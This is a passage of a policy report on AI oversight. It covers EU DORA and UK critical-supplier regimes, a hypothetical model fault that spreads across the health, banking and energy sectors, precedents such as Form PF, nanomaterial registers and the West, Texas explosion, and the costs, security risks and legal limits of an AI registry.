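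*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the Dora list includes some EU subsidiaries. Such a limit would matter a great deal for AI developers, because the engineers who can explain a fault may work for an American parent company that an EU inspector can't visit.

Supervisors have good reason to look at banks' suppliers as well as the banks. Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual incident report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The figure doesn't show how many of those failures involved AI, or whether direct oversight of suppliers has prevented any.

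Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar, except that the Treasury chooses the suppliers. In July 2026 it designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). It added five companies in November, including Bloomberg and the asset manager BlackRock, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

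The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee these suppliers. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures. Otherwise a bank could treat the designation as a guarantee and stop checking.

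### Are AI developers covered?

The registers already include AI developers, but those that specialise in AI are not yet under direct EU oversight. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that DORA counts any outside company that provides software, data analytics or cloud computing as a technology supplier. A bank that buys a model from OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore record the contract, but neither company is among the 19 suppliers with a lead overseer.

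At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, perhaps because banks would find it easier to buy from a supervised supplier.

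For now, oversight can depend on how a bank buys the model. Banks can get Anthropic's Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's cloud company has a lead overseer who can ask how it manages the service, but that oversight doesn't extend to how Anthropic trained or tested the model. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, there is no lead overseer, even though the model may have the same faults.

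An indirect purchase can also hide the developer, because the bank's contract may be with a software firm that rents a model from someone else. Banks list the subcontractors behind services that support their critical functions on DORA's standard form, so the developer's name should appear in the most important cases, though it may not for a minor tool. The form also identifies companies and services rather than model versions, so a supervisor can find banks that use a developer's products more easily than banks that use a faulty version.

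Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The European Central Bank has urged financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange backups with other providers (Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*). Running the same model on a second cloud provider protects a firm from a power failure at the first, but a fault in the model would affect both.

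### One fault, three customers

Suppose that in late 2028 an update makes a model ignore the last pages of very long documents. Three software firms have built tools on the model for a hospital, a bank and a grid operator in the same EU country. The hospital's tool counts as a medical device. By then, the Act's rules for high-risk products will apply in all three fields.

Suppose an AI tool's summary of a patient's file leaves out an allergy, and the patient has a serious reaction to a drug. The hospital is the first to notice and tells the tool's maker, which has at most 15 days under medical device law to report the injury to the device regulator. The regulator asks why the tool failed, and the maker finds that the model never used the end of the file. If the model's developer won't provide its test results, the regulator asks the AI Office, which has 30 days to answer. Even if the regulator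 causes no delay, it could still be waiting for an explanation 45 days after the maker learned of the injury.

**The bank notices weeks later.** An auditor finds that the tool gave good scores to several applicants whose largest debts were on the last page. The bank corrects the files and complains to its software supplier. A few bad loans are probably not a "serious incident" under the AI Act, which limits that term to harms such as injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. They are probably not a major technology incident under DORA either. The bank's supervisor may not learn of the problem until its next inspection.

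The grid operator doesn't notice when its tool omits a warning about an overheating transformer at the end of a maintenance report. When the transformer fails months later, investigators find the warning in the original report and may blame the engineer who didn't act on it. If the failure seriously disrupts the electricity supply and investigators trace it to the tool, the tool's maker has two days to report the incident to the national authority. By then, the hospital's regulator has known about the fault for half a year.

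The AI Office is best placed to connect these events. The device regulator contacts it when it needs help, and developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to it directly. Its staff could then ask the developer whether other products share the fault. But Article 75, which governs requests between the Office and national authorities, doesn't require the Office to warn the bank's supervisor or the energy regulator when a device regulator asks a question, so the warning depends on an official thinking to send it.

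If the registry only provides information, the device regulator could call the registry on the first day without showing that its own investigation was stuck. Registry staff would look up the model, ask the developer about the fault and warn other agencies the same week. But they might not know which agencies to warn, because the American proposals make customer lists optional. They would then have to alert every sector regulator, and regulators would soon stop reading the alerts if the registry sent them for every small fault.

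DORA's registers would work well if a bank found the fault first and told its supervisor. The supervisor could search the registers for the software supplier or the developer and contact every affected bank within days. Nobody would warn the hospital or the grid operator, because the registers cover only financial firms and the supervisor has no duty to consider risks outside finance.

### Where responsibility gets lost

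Some of these delays come from reporting thresholds. Each regulator waits for harm that is serious in its own field, so a fault that causes minor trouble in ten fields may never be reported to any regulator. An office that received reports of minor faults from all ten could see the pattern, but requiring every customer to report every wrong summary would produce an enormous number of reports. Putting the duty on the developer would be more practical, because it already receives complaints from all its customers. A rule could require the developer to report any fault that customers in two or more regulated fields had confirmed, even if nobody was hurt.

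The AI Office could also investigate and find no violation. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and the largest developers to manage systemic risks, but no rule requires a model to read a document to the end. The tool's maker has to ensure that the tool works. The Office would have a stronger case if the developer had known about the fault and left it out of the documentation it must give to firms that build on the model, because that documentation has to explain the model's limits. Who is responsible may therefore depend on when the developer first knew about the fault, which a dated registry entry could help establish.

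If the developer didn't know, each company can plausibly blame another. The developer can argue that nobody should use a general-purpose model for allergy records without testing it on long files. The maker can reply that the device passed its tests before the update. The hospital relied on a device that had met every legal requirement. Requiring developers to announce updates in advance would help more here than adding another investigator, because the maker could repeat its tests before patients depended on the new version.

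Regulators can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose the bank's tool runs on a Google model that the supplier rents from Google's cloud business. The AI Office can question Google about the model, the financial supervisor can question the bank about the lending tool, and Google Cloud's lead overseer can ask about the service that connects them. All three might request the same record of the faulty update, each for its own reason. Google would then have to prepare three answers, and the agencies might never compare them.

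Public model identifiers could fix much of this if the central office listed one for each version of a model and sector regulators required firms to record the ones they use. When the device regulator reported a fault, the central office would send the identifier to the other regulators, and each would search its own records. The bank's supervisor would find a match within minutes, while a regulator with no match could ignore the alert. The central office would not need a complete list of customers, which developers regard as a trade secret and which could be a target for theft.

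The people closest to the danger should act first. Within an hour, a hospital can tell its staff to read the original notes, long before any official fully understands the problem. The device regulator can then extend that instruction to other hospitals, and the energy regulator can order grid operators to check the ends of their reports. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense only if the fault is dangerous in nearly every use or if the developer won't fix it. But if a model helps someone build a weapon, the central authority has to act first, because no regulator oversees that user and the user doesn't want to stop.

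### What each side would accept

Supporters of registering first could accept most of the EU's division of work, since the AI Office learns about the largest models and sector regulators handle most uses. They would object that a regulator can use the 30-day procedure only when it cannot finish an investigation. They would also have to decide whether confidential filings go only to a dozen registry officials or to every inspector in every agency.

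People who want to leave AI to sector regulators have reason to like DORA, which gives an existing regulator access to suppliers without creating a new AI agency. Many could also accept a central list of identifiers with no powers attached. They object to the AI Office's exclusive power over developers' own products, because it can put officials with no experience of a field in charge of a product used in that field. The Omnibus's exceptions for devices, infrastructure and banks partly address that objection.

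Supporters of a stronger central authority would let sector regulators handle faults like the missing pages. They would say that the EU's powers are too weak where they matter most. The AI Office can withdraw a dangerous model, but models don't need its approval before release, and a lead overseer can only recommend changes. The three groups therefore still disagree mainly about who may stop a model, and when. All of them could support better information sharing in the meantime.

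Good records would show which arrangement exchanges information best. The AI Office could publish how many requests it received from national authorities, how often it met the 30-day limit, and how many cases it declined after a four-month wait. Developers could count how often two agencies asked for the same document. Studies of faults that affected more than one sector could record when each regulator and the customers learned of them.

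The most useful number is how long news of a fault takes to get from one regulator to the others, and governments can measure it without waiting for an accident. In an exercise, an official could give the device regulator a realistic report of a fault and time how long the bank's supervisor and the energy regulator take to hear of it. If they hear within two days, the existing contacts between agencies are good enough and a new office would add little. If they still haven't heard after a month, the law should require someone to tell them. Repeating the exercise in a country that relies on sector regulators alone would give the first direct comparison between the two systems.

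## Does registered information turn into rules at other agencies?

Hadfield expects a registry to influence other agencies' rules. When the registry's experts recognise a risk, this "can prompt lawmaking in other appropriate agencies and government departments", and their expertise can spread there too. The case for registering first depends on this prediction, but Hadfield doesn't test it. Regulators of investment funds, new materials and dangerous chemicals have already collected information in one place in the hope of using it elsewhere, with mixed results.

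### How knowledge gets from a registry to another agency

If the staff of a US registry noticed that several developers' own tests show models ignoring the last pages of long documents, they could let the FDA read the filings. The FDA would get all the detail, but only someone who can interpret tests of a language model could use it. The staff could instead write a short warning that explains the fault and how to check for it, and then answer the FDA's questions. A warning is easier to act on, but the staff may not know which faults matter most in a hospital.

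The registry could also lend the FDA an engineer for six months. The engineer would teach the device reviewers what to ask about a model and learn what reviewers need to know. This is probably the best way to spread expertise, but a registry with a handful of employees can't spare many of them.

The two agencies could write a rule together, each using its own legal powers, or they could agree only on common definitions and forms. McKernon and colleagues argue that agencies working from the same information are more likely to take compatible approaches to AI. A shared identifier for each model version would be a good first step.

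Much of this contact would never produce a rule, and often it shouldn't. The FDA could respond to the warning within weeks by writing to device makers or testing a few products. A rule takes much longer, but makers must follow it.

### From a confidential filing to a binding rule

If the FDA wants a rule, its lawyers must first confirm that the registry's staff may share the filings, since a law that promises developers secrecy may let only some agencies see them. The FDA then needs a legal power that fits the problem. It can set performance standards for many medical devices, so it could require any device that summarises patient records to pass a test on long files. It couldn't use that power to make the developer fix the underlying model.

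FDA staff would then draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits. If the rule is significant enough, a White House office reviews it, normally for up to 90 days. The FDA then publishes the proposal with its reasons, and anyone can comment, typically for about 60 days. Device makers might argue that the test is too expensive, or doctors that it misses other dangerous omissions. The FDA has to consider these comments and answer the important ones when it publishes the final rule.

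A device maker can then challenge the rule in court, perhaps by arguing that Congress never gave the FDA the power to make it. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2024, judges have decided such questions themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of the law. The maker might also argue that the FDA's evidence doesn't support the rule, and the registry's promise of secrecy then becomes a problem.

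### The evidence has to be public

American courts generally expect an agency to publish the important technical evidence behind a rule in time for people to criticise it. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington sent pollution limits for cement plants back to the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because manufacturers hadn't had a proper chance to examine the test results behind them. In 2008 the same court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission, which had blacked out parts of the staff studies of radio interference it relied on. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that the law on rulemaking doesn't require this disclosure. The Supreme Court could therefore relax the requirement one day.

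The registry proposals promise developers confidentiality. If the FDA based a rule on developers' filings, device makers would want to know which models failed, how often and on what test. The FDA could lose a court challenge to the rule if it withheld this information, but publishing it could break the promise of confidentiality. Developers would also put less in their next filings after seeing the disclosure.

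Courts have sometimes let agencies withhold genuine trade secrets when critics could still see enough to comment usefully. But a rule that rests mainly on secret test results would be easy to challenge in court.

### Ways to use secret information in a public rule

One solution is to publish only totals and averages, which works well for large groups, but very few American companies build frontier systems. If two developers file results and the FDA publishes an average failure rate of 12 percent, a developer whose own rate is 4 percent can work out that its rival's is 20 percent. With five developers the calculation is harder, but journalists and competitors could still guess a lot.

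Registry staff could instead publish a summary, such as "at least three developers found that their models missed information near the end of files longer than 300 pages". This protects the companies better. But a device maker can't tell from this whether the tests were any good, so a summary alone is weak support for an expensive rule.

The FDA could also collect the evidence again itself by asking device makers for their results on long files and telling them in advance what it would publish. This would separate the public evidence from the confidential filings, but it would be slow. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency usually has to invite comments on its questions and get White House approval before asking them of ten or more people or companies.

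For many AI faults, the FDA has a quicker way to get evidence for a rule. Once the registry has told it where to look, FDA staff can buy ordinary access to several models, test them on long made-up patient files, and publish the files and the results. The secret filing then serves only as a tip, and anyone can repeat the experiment that supports the rule. Financial regulators have no equivalent, because they can't recreate a hedge fund's debts on their own computers.

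This method doesn't suit every danger. Publishing a test that gets a model to explain how to make a virus could help someone make one, and outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. In such cases, an agency could show the evidence to a few lawyers and experts for each side who promise to keep it secret, though the public would still have to trust them. The Federal Communications Commission handles some company documents this way.

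### What Form PF led to

The closest precedent in finance is Form PF, a confidential form on which managers of hedge funds, private equity funds and other private funds report the funds' size, borrowing and investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, has collected it since July 2012. Congress required this after the 2008 financial crisis, partly to help the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators that looks for dangers to the whole financial system. By mid-2025, 4,002 managers were reporting on 54,206 funds, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026).

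The SEC shares the filings with FSOC's research office, the Federal Reserve and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, under agreements that restrict how those agencies use the data. It also publishes more than 140 tables of statistics, with figures that are rounded or masked and usually at least six months old. In 2024 the SEC contributed an analysis of the filings to FSOC's annual report. A year later FSOC updated that analysis using only the public tables, so even heavily processed data can be useful to another agency.

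In 2016 a group of officials from several agencies told FSOC that Form PF and new records of derivatives trades had greatly improved their understanding of hedge funds and helped them see which data were still missing (Lumb, 2016, *FSOC working group on hedge funds recommends further analysis and monitoring*).

One large gap was in data on *repo*, short-term loans in which the borrower hands over bonds as security. Hedge funds borrow heavily through repo deals made directly with a lender, and regulators had no detailed record of these deals. This mattered in March 2020, when the market for US government bonds seized up. An official told FSOC that hedge funds had increased their exposure to these bonds by $960 billion in the two years before the pandemic, according to the *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2022). The working group concluded that hedge funds' sales had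 contributed materially to the disruption but weren't its only cause.

FSOC's *Statement on Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (February 2022) supported the group's recommendation that the Office of Financial Research find a way to get better repo data. The office ran a pilot that summer and proposed a rule in January 2023, writing in the Federal Register that the pilot had "critically informed" its plans. It received more than 30 comment letters and published the final rule, *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions*, in May 2024.

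This is the best example in finance of the effect Hadfield predicts. Information one agency collected helped officials from several agencies find a problem, and another agency wrote a rule. But the rule only requires companies to report more data, and it came eight years after FSOC first called for permanent repo reporting and 26 years after the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed through repo from lenders who didn't know how much it owed the others. The turmoil of 2020 probably did more than Form PF to make the rule urgent. In February 2025 MFA's *Request for an Extension of the Compliance Date* (2025), a letter from a fund industry group, asked the Treasury for more time and a review of the rule.

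The SEC had less success when it tried to change how fund managers treat investors. It argued in 2022 that a decade of overseeing managers and collecting their data had shown a need for stronger rules. The rule it adopted the next year restricted special deals for favoured investors and some fees that managers charge. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. Judge Engelhardt (2024) wrote in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the post-crisis law had imposed registration and "carefully limited" reporting duties on private fund managers. *Fifth Circuit Vacates Private Fund Adviser Rule*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that neither of the two legal provisions the SEC relied on authorised the rule.

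In this case, the SEC ran the register and had the expertise but lacked the power to act. A law that creates an AI registry likewise won't give the FDA or an energy regulator new powers unless Congress adds them.

Form PF filings also gave regulators no warning of a major failure. Archegos, a firm that managed one family's fortune, collapsed in March 2021 and cost several large financial institutions more than $10 billion. Officials told FSOC that they had little information about such firms. The Federal Reserve responded with a letter reminding banks how to manage this kind of risk. The losses, rather than a filing, prompted the letter, which was much quicker to issue than a rule.

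Regulators now want to scale back the form. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) summarizes a joint plan with the CFTC to raise the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion. Almost half the managers who now file would no longer have to, but the form would still cover more than 90 percent of the assets now reported, according to the full proposal, CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026). SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has questioned whether the form is much use for finding risks to the financial system and would prefer fewer, better-chosen questions (ACA Global's *The SEC and CFTC Extend Compliance Date for Form PF 2024 Amendments*).

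A joint form is also hard to keep up to date. The two commissions agreed on major changes in February 2024 but have since postponed them four times, most recently to July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*.

### Registers of nanomaterials

In the 2000s nanomaterials were, like AI today, new, useful and poorly understood. They are made of extremely small particles, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same chemical. Officials didn't know which nanomaterials were being sold or how dangerous they were, so several governments began by asking companies for this information.

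| Scheme | Dates | What companies supplied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK voluntary reporting scheme | September 2006 to September 2008 | About a dozen submissions | No compulsory British register |
| US Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program | January 2008 to December 2009 | Information from about 30 companies on some 130 materials | A compulsory reporting rule in January 2017 |
| French register | Since January 2013 | A yearly declaration for each substance above 100 grams; more than 3,000 in the first year | Statistics and research, but no well-known restriction |
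| EU observatory | Since June 2017 | Nothing new, because it gathers existing information | EU chemicals law already had its own reporting duties |

The voluntary schemes did badly. A year into its programme, the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the American market. Only four companies had agreed to join the more demanding half, which was meant to produce new test data. The EPA made reporting compulsory eight years after it published that estimate. As with repo, the first attempt to collect information led mainly to a stronger reporting requirement.

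In the meantime, the EPA restricted some nanomaterials, including certain carbon nanotubes, through a separate review that companies must go through before making a new chemical. Supporters of a central AI authority can fairly point out that these limits came from an approval procedure, not the voluntary register.

France got far more information by making its register compulsory. It also named public health and workplace safety bodies that could receive the confidential data. The register could show who was selling a substance but not whether it was harmful. France's best-known action on nanoparticles, suspending the food colouring titanium dioxide from January 2020, instead followed laboratory studies that raised fears of cancer.

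The European Commission considered an EU-wide register of nanomaterials but chose an observatory, a public website run by the EU's chemicals agency. The observatory cost companies less, but it relies partly on data from the compulsory French and Belgian registers, so it is a poor argument against compulsory filing. In 2018 the EU also changed its main chemicals law to require specific information on nanomaterials from January 2020. It needed no new register for this because companies were already registering chemicals under that law.

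### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, ammonium nitrate stored there exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The company had told the Texas health department that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate at the end of 2012. Companies holding as little as 400 pounds of the fertiliser could also have to report to a federal Department of Homeland Security programme that protected dangerous chemicals from terrorists. The West plant had about 1,350 times that amount, but it had never reported to the department, whose officials didn't know it existed. Both agencies relied on companies to file, and nobody had routinely compared their lists.

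Comparing the lists might not have prevented the disaster. The plant kept an explosive chemical in wooden bins inside a building that could burn, but Homeland Security's inspectors were concerned with theft and sabotage, not fire safety. They might still have noticed the danger and called someone. The failure to link the lists was serious, but so was the lack of strong rules for storing the chemical.

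The explosion quickly changed how agencies shared information. In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to share data better with each other and with the states, and officials began matching lists to find plants that hadn't reported. Texas passed a law in 2015 that let fire marshals inspect ammonium nitrate stores. Federal safety rules changed much less. The EPA revised its rules on preventing chemical accidents in 2017 and again in 2024, and both times left ammonium nitrate off the list of covered chemicals. Congress let the Homeland Security programme expire in July 2023, which also ended the duty to report to it.

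### What usually has to happen as well

No register in these cases was enough on its own to produce a substantive rule at another agency. Officials who had some information mostly used it to justify collecting more. When governments restricted something, there was usually also a disaster, laboratory evidence of harm, or an approval procedure that let them act on each product.

Giving someone the job of looking across agencies also helped. FSOC's working group, made up of staff from six institutions, found a gap that none of their agencies had filled. The people who held the two lists before the West explosion had no such group. An AI registry would therefore be more likely to influence the FDA if the law required regular meetings with sector regulators and required each regulator to answer a formal warning, even if only to explain why it would not act.

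### Why AI could be easier or harder

AI changes much faster than investment funds or fertiliser. FSOC made its repo recommendation nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and by the time the final rule came out, GPT-4 was more than a year old. If rulemaking took that long for AI, a rule about one model's fault would come after customers had switched to other models. Agencies would do better to write rules that apply to any model, such as a duty to test on the longest files a hospital uses, and to use guidance for particular faults.

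Financial regulators also employ economists who understand debt and could analyse the Form PF data when it arrived, whereas most of the people who understand large AI models work for the companies that build them. Reading filings will teach officials something, but Hadfield doesn't expect it to close the gap. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a further change called *regulatory markets*.

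Under that plan, a government would set the result it wants and license private firms to work out how to achieve it. For example, it could require that a model not make building a biological weapon easier for terrorists than existing methods do. Each developer would choose a licensed firm and follow its technical requirements, and the government would check that the firm's methods worked. A medical or banking regulator could set goals in its field without employing many AI specialists. As with the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, developers might choose the most lenient firm, and the government lacks the expertise it would need to notice.

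Officials can also reproduce many AI faults cheaply and in public. Testing nanoparticles on animals took months, but the FDA could test ten models on a thousand long files in a day.

### A fair test of a registry's influence

Congress requires the SEC to report every year on how it uses Form PF, and the 2026 report was the thirteenth. These reports describe general uses, such as choosing which fund managers to inspect and estimating the effects of proposed rules. They don't link specific rules to specific findings, and the SEC summarises its inspections only broadly because they are confidential, so outsiders still can't tell how much the form has changed policy.

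An AI registry could keep a dated log of every finding it sends to another agency. For each finding, officials would record whether the agency already knew, what it did, and how long it took. If the FDA had already heard about the long-document fault from hospitals, for example, the registry shouldn't get credit for the FDA's response. Officials could keep the log secret at first and publish the totals each year.

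Counting only new rules would be misleading. A registry might show that a feared danger is rare and so stop an agency from writing a bad rule, which is as useful as prompting a good one. It might also send so many warnings that a few match later rules by chance. The log should therefore also include false alarms, decisions not to regulate, and quicker responses such as guidance and inspections.

A government could measure the effect more directly by starting to share registry information with some sector regulators a year before others, then comparing how soon each group finds and deals with faults that affect both. With only a few agencies, the comparison would be rough, because a strong medical regulator might do better than a weak education regulator anyway. Comparing each agency with its own earlier record would help.

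Whether the registry spreads expertise needs a separate test. Officials at the FDA and at a bank supervisor could each review a made-up developer filing with several serious errors before the sharing starts, and another of similar difficulty a year later. If they find many more of the errors the second time, and officials at agencies without access to the registry don't improve as much, the registry is probably spreading expertise as Hadfield hopes. If only the registry's own staff improve, the registry has trained a few specialists and the other agencies still depend on them.

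## What registration costs, and what the law allows

Supporters of an AI registry say it would cost little, and official figures mostly support this for the largest developers. There is much less evidence on costs for smaller developers, buyers and the registry office itself, and none of the figures includes the damage if someone steals the registry's files.

### What developers would pay

The best official estimate comes from the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). The department expected the newly covered companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its survey, and thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, if there are 15 companies, and 1,000 hours each if there are five.

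*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024), a trade association's reply, objects that the 333-hour estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, but gives no figure of its own. The proposed timetable gives the complaint some support. After each notification, a company would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer a follow-up, so it would probably have needed staff available all year. CCIA wanted reports only once or twice a year, and 60 days for answers.

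If the true burden is ten times the official one and each hour costs $200, a developer would spend about $670,000 a year on filing. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Even this pessimistic estimate of yearly filing costs is only about half a percent of the cost of one training run.

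Delaying a release can cost a developer much more than the paperwork. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a public registry and make developers give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a three-week wait postpones $105 million in sales. A developer could reduce the loss by finishing its own tests during those weeks. A registry that accepts filings on the day of release avoids this delay.

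Small developers mostly avoid these costs for now, because few of them can afford enough compute to cross the threshold. The Commerce Department certified that its rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small organisations. Supporters of California's law said it would put no burden on smaller companies, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The same analysis notes that developers who meet only the compute threshold must still publish a limited report.

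This protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a 10^26-operation run falls to $10 million, the same $670,000 would be nearly 7 percent of it. Lawmakers would then have to raise the threshold or give small developers a shorter form. Universities may also need an exemption, because the Commerce rule's definition of a company could include them. New York already exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

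### Buyers and the registry office

None of the official estimates includes verification by buyers. If 100,000 organisations each checked five models a year, at ten minutes a check, they would spend about 83,000 hours, almost 17 times what the Commerce Department expected from all developers together. McKernon and colleagues suggest a digital certificate, like the one that lets a web browser confirm a site's identity. Software could check it automatically and save most of those hours, though someone at a hospital would still need to ask the supplier why a model had no entry. They would also consider giving buyers six to 12 months to prepare after the registry opens.

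The most detailed estimate of the office's own costs comes from California. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The department said its existing budget could not cover this. Legislators then made the Office of Emergency Services responsible for incident reports instead, but the final analysis repeated the Justice Department's figures. The estimate covers incident reports and enforcement, but not a database of confidential model details.

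In a 2024 estimate for a bill on voluntary AI guidelines, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that each employee at the federal standards institute would cost $270,000 a year. At that rate, ten specialists for a registry would cost $2.7 million a year, and secure computers would add to that. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so hiring people who can understand the filings may be harder than funding the office.

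Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers pay "pro rata shares" of the expenses of the office that registers them. This spares taxpayers the expense, but the law gives no formula for calculating the shares. Equal shares would be a greater burden for a developer with $501 million in revenue than for one with $50 billion.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, which would do little to deter a company of this size. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as McKernon and colleagues recommend, would be a better deterrent.

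### A single target for spies and criminals

A registry would put in one place facts that a spy would otherwise have to steal from several companies. McKernon and colleagues point out that, besides test results, the files might include the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model.

The Commerce Department proposed that companies notify it by email and said it would later send instructions for the more detailed answers. CCIA asked for a safer way to submit information and for limits on how much the department collected.

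The US government already had a break-in of this kind in January 2024, when intruders got into the online system for the Homeland Security chemicals programme. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned companies that the intruders might have seen security plans and assessments of each site's weaknesses. Congress had let the programme lapse six months earlier, but the government still had the files. An AI registry should have to delete old files on a fixed schedule.

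The office can also reduce the damage by holding less.

| Where the details are | What officials can do | What a thief gets from the registry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full files at the registry | Compare all developers immediately | Every developer's secrets | One break-in exposes the whole industry |
| Summaries at the registry | Compare developers roughly and decide whom to question | Broad facts and results | Officials have no originals to check the summaries against |
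| Full files at the developer's premises | Read original records during a visit | Little beyond names and a list of records | Visits are slow, and the developer could alter a record beforehand |

Developers could address the last weakness by filing a digital fingerprint of each document on the day they finish it. An inspector could later recalculate the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed the document, though this would not show whether its contents were true. New York already requires developers that black out parts of their published reports to keep the full versions for five years, but that clause doesn't expressly give the office a right to read them.

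Inspections have legal limits too. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to raise objections with a neutral official before complying. Congress could give AI developers a quick hearing for such objections.

The registry should probably hold names, model identifiers, training compute and summaries of test results, because it needs them in an emergency. Developers can keep training methods and working techniques for defeating safeguards in their own files until an inspector has a reason to read them.

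### Can the President create a registry without Congress?

The Commerce Department based its 2024 rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The Act specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It also lets the President demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

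The department argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. This is a reasonable basis for a survey of the defence industry, and the Act's definition of national defence extends to homeland security. It is a weaker basis for a permanent registry that helps medical and banking regulators write rules, because problems such as a missing allergy in a patient's record have little to do with defence.

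Another weakness is that the power to demand information is in a part of the Act that expires unless Congress renews it. The extension in force when the department proposed its rule ran only to September 2025. A court might also doubt that Congress meant an old law on defence production to support lasting oversight of a new industry. Under the *major questions doctrine*, judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an approval scheme for AI models would need new legislation for this reason. A rule that requires only a short filing is more likely to survive a court challenge without new legislation.

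Congress could end the uncertainty with a short statute. A bill introduced in June 2026 would require certain developers to report to the commerce secretary, but it went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9477*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. States have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so their agencies don't have to rely on a broad reading of an old statute.

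### When a form becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising, they have usually upheld such a law if it reasonably serves a public purpose and doesn't burden the business too much.

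The closest current case is a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a twelve-topic summary of their training data (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by making it give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

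On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continues (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). The lawyer Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that the court should apply a relaxed standard because the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Another brief, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the disclosures are commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI also sued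 in April to stop Colorado's AI law.

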